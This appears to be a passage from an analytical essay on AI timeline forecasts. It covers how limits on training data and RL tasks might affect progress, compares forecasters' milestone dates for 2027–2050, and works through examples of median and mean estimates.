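Rough estimates of the cost of covering 800 occupations run from under $1 billion to over $500 billion, so Millidge is right about the expense only if each occupation needs a great many tasks. The comparison with rule-based programs is also flawed, because a rule for diagnosing infections was useless to a program that did anything else, whereas a model that trains on mathematics gets better at some other subjects. Millidge himself noted that new network designs and optimisers had started to contribute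 more, so the overall trend might continue even as the easy gains from data slowed.

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI forecasters write, set out the opposite case. A rich company can find a valuable skill that its models lack, build training data for it, include the data in the next training run and repeat. Its models would still learn much less efficiently than people, but they might automate most jobs within a decade or so. The commenter added that models already improve at some things they never trained on, that AI is starting to automate the building of training data, and that faster AI research could bring any missing ideas within a few years. (The commenter hadn't chosen between this view and Millidge's, but gave it substantial weight.)

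The commenter also suggested that models might reach a kind of escape velocity, where each new skill needs less training than the last. Suppose the $k$-th occupation needs

$$n_k = 2{,}000 \times k^{-a}$$

tasks, where $a$ measures how quickly earlier training reduces the need for more.

| $a$ | Tasks for the 10th occupation | Tasks for the 800th | Total for 800 occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.6 million |
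| 0.5 | 632 | 71 | 110,000 |
| 1 | 200 | 2 or 3 | 14,500 |

Even in the middle row, the total falls by more than 90%, and by the end the model learns a new occupation from a few dozen examples, much as a person does. Nobody outside the AI companies can estimate $a$, because the companies don't publish their training data, and the transfer experiments on small models gave mixed results.

Another commenter objected that a project is more than a set of tasks, since somebody has to decide which tasks are worth doing. A model might learn every task in a job and still be unable to run a year-long project. The commenter thought AI could manage half of all one- to three-year tasks by 2030 without being able to replace managers.

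### Patel's dilemma

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, used Millidge's observation to pose a dilemma. If models will soon learn on the job, as people do without rehearsing every piece of software they might one day use, then training them on each skill in advance is pointless. If they won't, then artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined roughly as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, isn't close.

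Patel's main example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides and deciding whether each dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. The AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the job includes many other small judgements. He thought building a training pipeline for each of them would not be worthwhile.

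One objection to Patel's argument is that companies need task-by-task training only to build an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to learn from experience. Patel found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people had worked on for most of a century. He also pointed out that an automated researcher doesn't need to make PowerPoint slides, so he took the companies' spending on office skills as a sign that they expect models to keep generalising poorly. Another objection is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it at work. Patel agreed about common tools such as web browsers, but said most jobs depend on skills specific to one company.

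The companies' spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. At the 2,000 tasks and $3,400 per task used earlier for covering the economy, covering one occupation would cost $6.8 million. An occupation with 100,000 workers earning $60,000 a year has a total wage bill of $6 billion, so a developer could recover the cost in a year by capturing a little over 0.1% of those wages as profit. The purchase would make sense even if the developer expected models to learn on the job two years later. One reader of Patel's essay similarly suggested that OpenAI's former bankers may simply have been working on a product for high-paying customers.

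The dilemma also leaves out a middle case, which Patel himself considers likely. He expects on-the-job learning to improve gradually, as learning from examples in a prompt has done since GPT-3 in 2020, and to take another 5 to 10 years to reach human level. During those years, a model could learn some things at work and still benefit a lot from training in advance.

Another reader suggested that practice in enough different environments could produce a general ability to pick up new tasks, so that building environments one at a time would be an early step towards general AI. GPT-3 is a precedent, because OpenAI trained it only to predict text, yet it could learn a task from a few examples. The reader proposed testing whether models that have trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster, without further training. The rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games fit this theory but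 don't settle it, because developers may have trained on similar games. The theory also doesn't imply short timelines, and the reader thought the process could easily take 5 or 10 years.

In December 2025 Patel expected AGI within a decade or two, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he expected superintelligence by 2030. He still says that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, but he now expects AI to improve itself quickly anyway, which is close to the route he had dismissed a year earlier. A forecaster can therefore accept all the dilemma's claims about today's models and still expect superintelligence soon, if models can do AI research without learning as people do.

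### Is better data already in the trend?

In September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disagreed with people who expected a sudden leap once AI companies bought good RL tasks instead of poor ones. He argued that better tasks had probably caused a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so a trend fitted to those years already assumes that tasks will keep improving. Many advances feel like breakthroughs to the people working on them, but together they produce a fairly straight trend line.

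The same reasoning suggests that the effort of building tasks is no reason to expect slower progress, since the existing trend took similar effort. For progress to leap ahead or slow down, tasks would have to improve faster or more slowly than before. Greenblatt thought companies could afford to keep building them. If a company spending $20 billion a year put a twentieth of that into tasks, it could buy a million at $1,000 each.

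He was clear that the trend could still break. Researchers might run out of advances, and the curve might turn out to be S-shaped or to speed up. AI might also start building good training environments for itself, though he expected that to happen gradually. Finally, there could be a breakthrough on the scale of the first large neural networks for images in 2012. He counted perhaps two of those in 20 years, or one a decade. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within three years is

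$$1 - e^{-3/10} \approx 26\%$$

His alternative rates, one every 20 years and one every 7, give 14% and 35%.

The trend broke upwards. Greenblatt's simple extrapolation in 2025 put AI about three years away from completing half of month-long tasks that are self-contained and easy to check. At the pace of 2026, METR's measure would reach that point around May 2027, more than a year early. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR estimates Anthropic's overall acceleration at about twofold. But METR attributes most of that acceleration to AI's help with research, so its estimate doesn't contradict Greenblatt's narrower claim about better tasks.

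It is harder for his argument to establish which trend already includes the data. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check is now about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. Its author, an experienced forecaster, had expected it to be about four times longer. The same post says that horizons on AI companies' internal tasks are only two or three times shorter than on METR's, and that this gap isn't growing quickly, but Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's records that it is much larger and widens every month.

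Greenblatt's argument works well for predicting progress on the kind of task used to measure the trend. It works much less well for sales or nursing, because the software trend shows how fast tasks for software have improved and is little evidence of whether anyone is building tasks for nursing. Greenblatt allowed for some of this, since he expected scores on easily checked tasks to run ahead of practical usefulness.

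### How forecasting models treat data

How a forecasting model accounts for data may matter more than the forecaster's view of data. Some models include an explicit limit. Villalobos and colleagues projected the year in which training sets would use up human text, and in Sourbut's model, time horizons grow more slowly when data grows more slowly. Forethought treats data shortages as slowing an intelligence explosion but not stopping it.

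Other models, including the AI Futures Project's, count data as part of algorithmic progress. The project's model tracks "effective compute", which is compute multiplied by software efficiency. According to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the model implicitly assumes that data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress.

That assumption can hide how much a data slowdown would delay a milestone. Suppose compute and software efficiency each grow fourfold a year, so that effective compute grows 16-fold, or four doublings. If half of the software doublings come from data, and data stops improving, the total falls to three doublings a year, and a milestone three years away would then be four years away. If data accounts for nine-tenths of the software doublings, the same milestone would be about five and a half years away. Both shares are consistent with Patel and Han's small experiment.

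Simple extrapolations leave data out altogether. The AI Futures Project uses one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. It assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate:

$$t = d \times \log_2 \left( \frac{U^* - 1}{U_0 - 1} \right)$$

$U_0$ is the uplift today, $U^*$ is the uplift that would amount to an Automated Coder, and $d$ is the doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, used an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. That gives about 21 months, or May 2028. Data doesn't appear in the formula, but a shortage could lengthen $d$. If $d$ were 7.5 months, the date would be April 2029. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the date about as much, to May 2029, even without a shortage.

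The group also extrapolated METR's time horizons and AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence. But the agreement is not much evidence about data limits, because each method assumes that past growth will continue, and all three predict a milestone in coding, where data is most plentiful. A data shortage in other fields would mostly affect what happens after that milestone.

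Eli Lifland, another of the project's forecasters, listed data among his reasons for adjusting the model's results by hand. He thought data could slow progress more or less than the model accounts for. He guessed that including data explicitly would lengthen timelines "a bit", at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data.

### Current forecasts

Those adjustments are small next to the changes forecasters made during 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August it had moved to November 2027.

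METR's report on Anthropic then changed forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given that pace a probability below 4%. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030, as Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

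Forecasters outside the group differ from it by a few months to more than 20 years. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one of the shortest forecasts, from Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes an episode in which Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil of Mechanize, which supplies RL tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls a panel of experts, has one of the longest forecasts. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares the panel's definition of AGI with those of other groups.

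| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | Mowshowitz |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Mowshowitz |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
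| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Patel |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Patel |
| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Patel |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Patel |
| Expert panel, April to May 2026 | AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050, if it happens this century | Lee |

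Christiano and the AI Futures Project assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Much of the remaining disagreement corresponds to how broad a milestone each forecast covers. The earliest dates are for automating AI research, and the latest are for AI that can do nearly every job.

Erdil's forecasts are a good example because he sells training tasks and knows that market well. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the main online shop for computer games, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. But he doesn't expect full automation until 13 years after that.

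The panel answered before METR published its report, and forecasters of this kind have a poor recent record on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. This is a weak reason to doubt the 2050 date, because 18 months of progress can't test a forecast about every occupation.

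Some forecasts cannot be tested. Lee notes that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. However, Benaich grades his predictions every year, and he marked two of his previous ten right, five partly right and three wrong.

### Medians, means and long tails

Forecasters can also appear to disagree because they summarise the same beliefs differently. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that progress stays on trend and superhuman AI arrives in 2029. There is a 30% chance that narrow data slows progress and it arrives in 2032, and a 10% chance that progress stalls until 2040. The median is 2029, because more than half of the probability falls there. The mean is later:

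$$0.6 \times 2029 + 0.3 \times 2032 + 0.1 \times 2040 = 2031$$

A forecaster who quotes the median would say that data limits make no difference, while one who quotes the mean would say that they add two years. The median also depends heavily on whether the "on trend" scenario has a probability above 50%. Moving 11 percentage points of probability from "on trend" to "slowed" would shift the median from 2029 to 2032, but the mean by only four months.

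Single dates exaggerate this effect, since the year AI would arrive is uncertain even if progress stays on trend. Suppose instead that the possible arrival dates are spread evenly from the start of 2027 to the start of 2031 if progress stays on trend, from 2030 to 2034 if it slows, and from 2035 to 2045 if it stalls.

| | Trend only | With the slowed and stalled scenarios | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
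| Median | Start of 2029 | March 2030 | 1.2 years |
| Mean | Start of 2029 | Start of 2031 | 2 years |
| Date by which arrival is 90% likely | August 2030 | Start of 2034 | 3.4 years |

The median now moves too, but the late tail moves almost three times as far. Real forecasts have much longer tails than this. In the August figures from the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070. His median and 90% dates were over 40 years apart, compared with 21 years for his colleague Brendan Halstead and less than two and a half years for Kokotajlo. Data was only one reason for Lifland's long tail, as he also allowed for mistakes in the model.

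As early dates pass without superhuman AI, later dates become more likely. If 2029 ended without it, the forecaster in the first example would have to drop the on-trend scenario. That would leave a 75% chance of 2032 and a 25% chance of 2040, with a median of 2032 and a mean of 2034. AI Futures Project told a reader to expect something similar from its own model. If progress looks slower than expected, its forecasters may become less certain about the date, because the remaining probability spreads over more years and they expect compute and human research labour to grow more slowly in later years.
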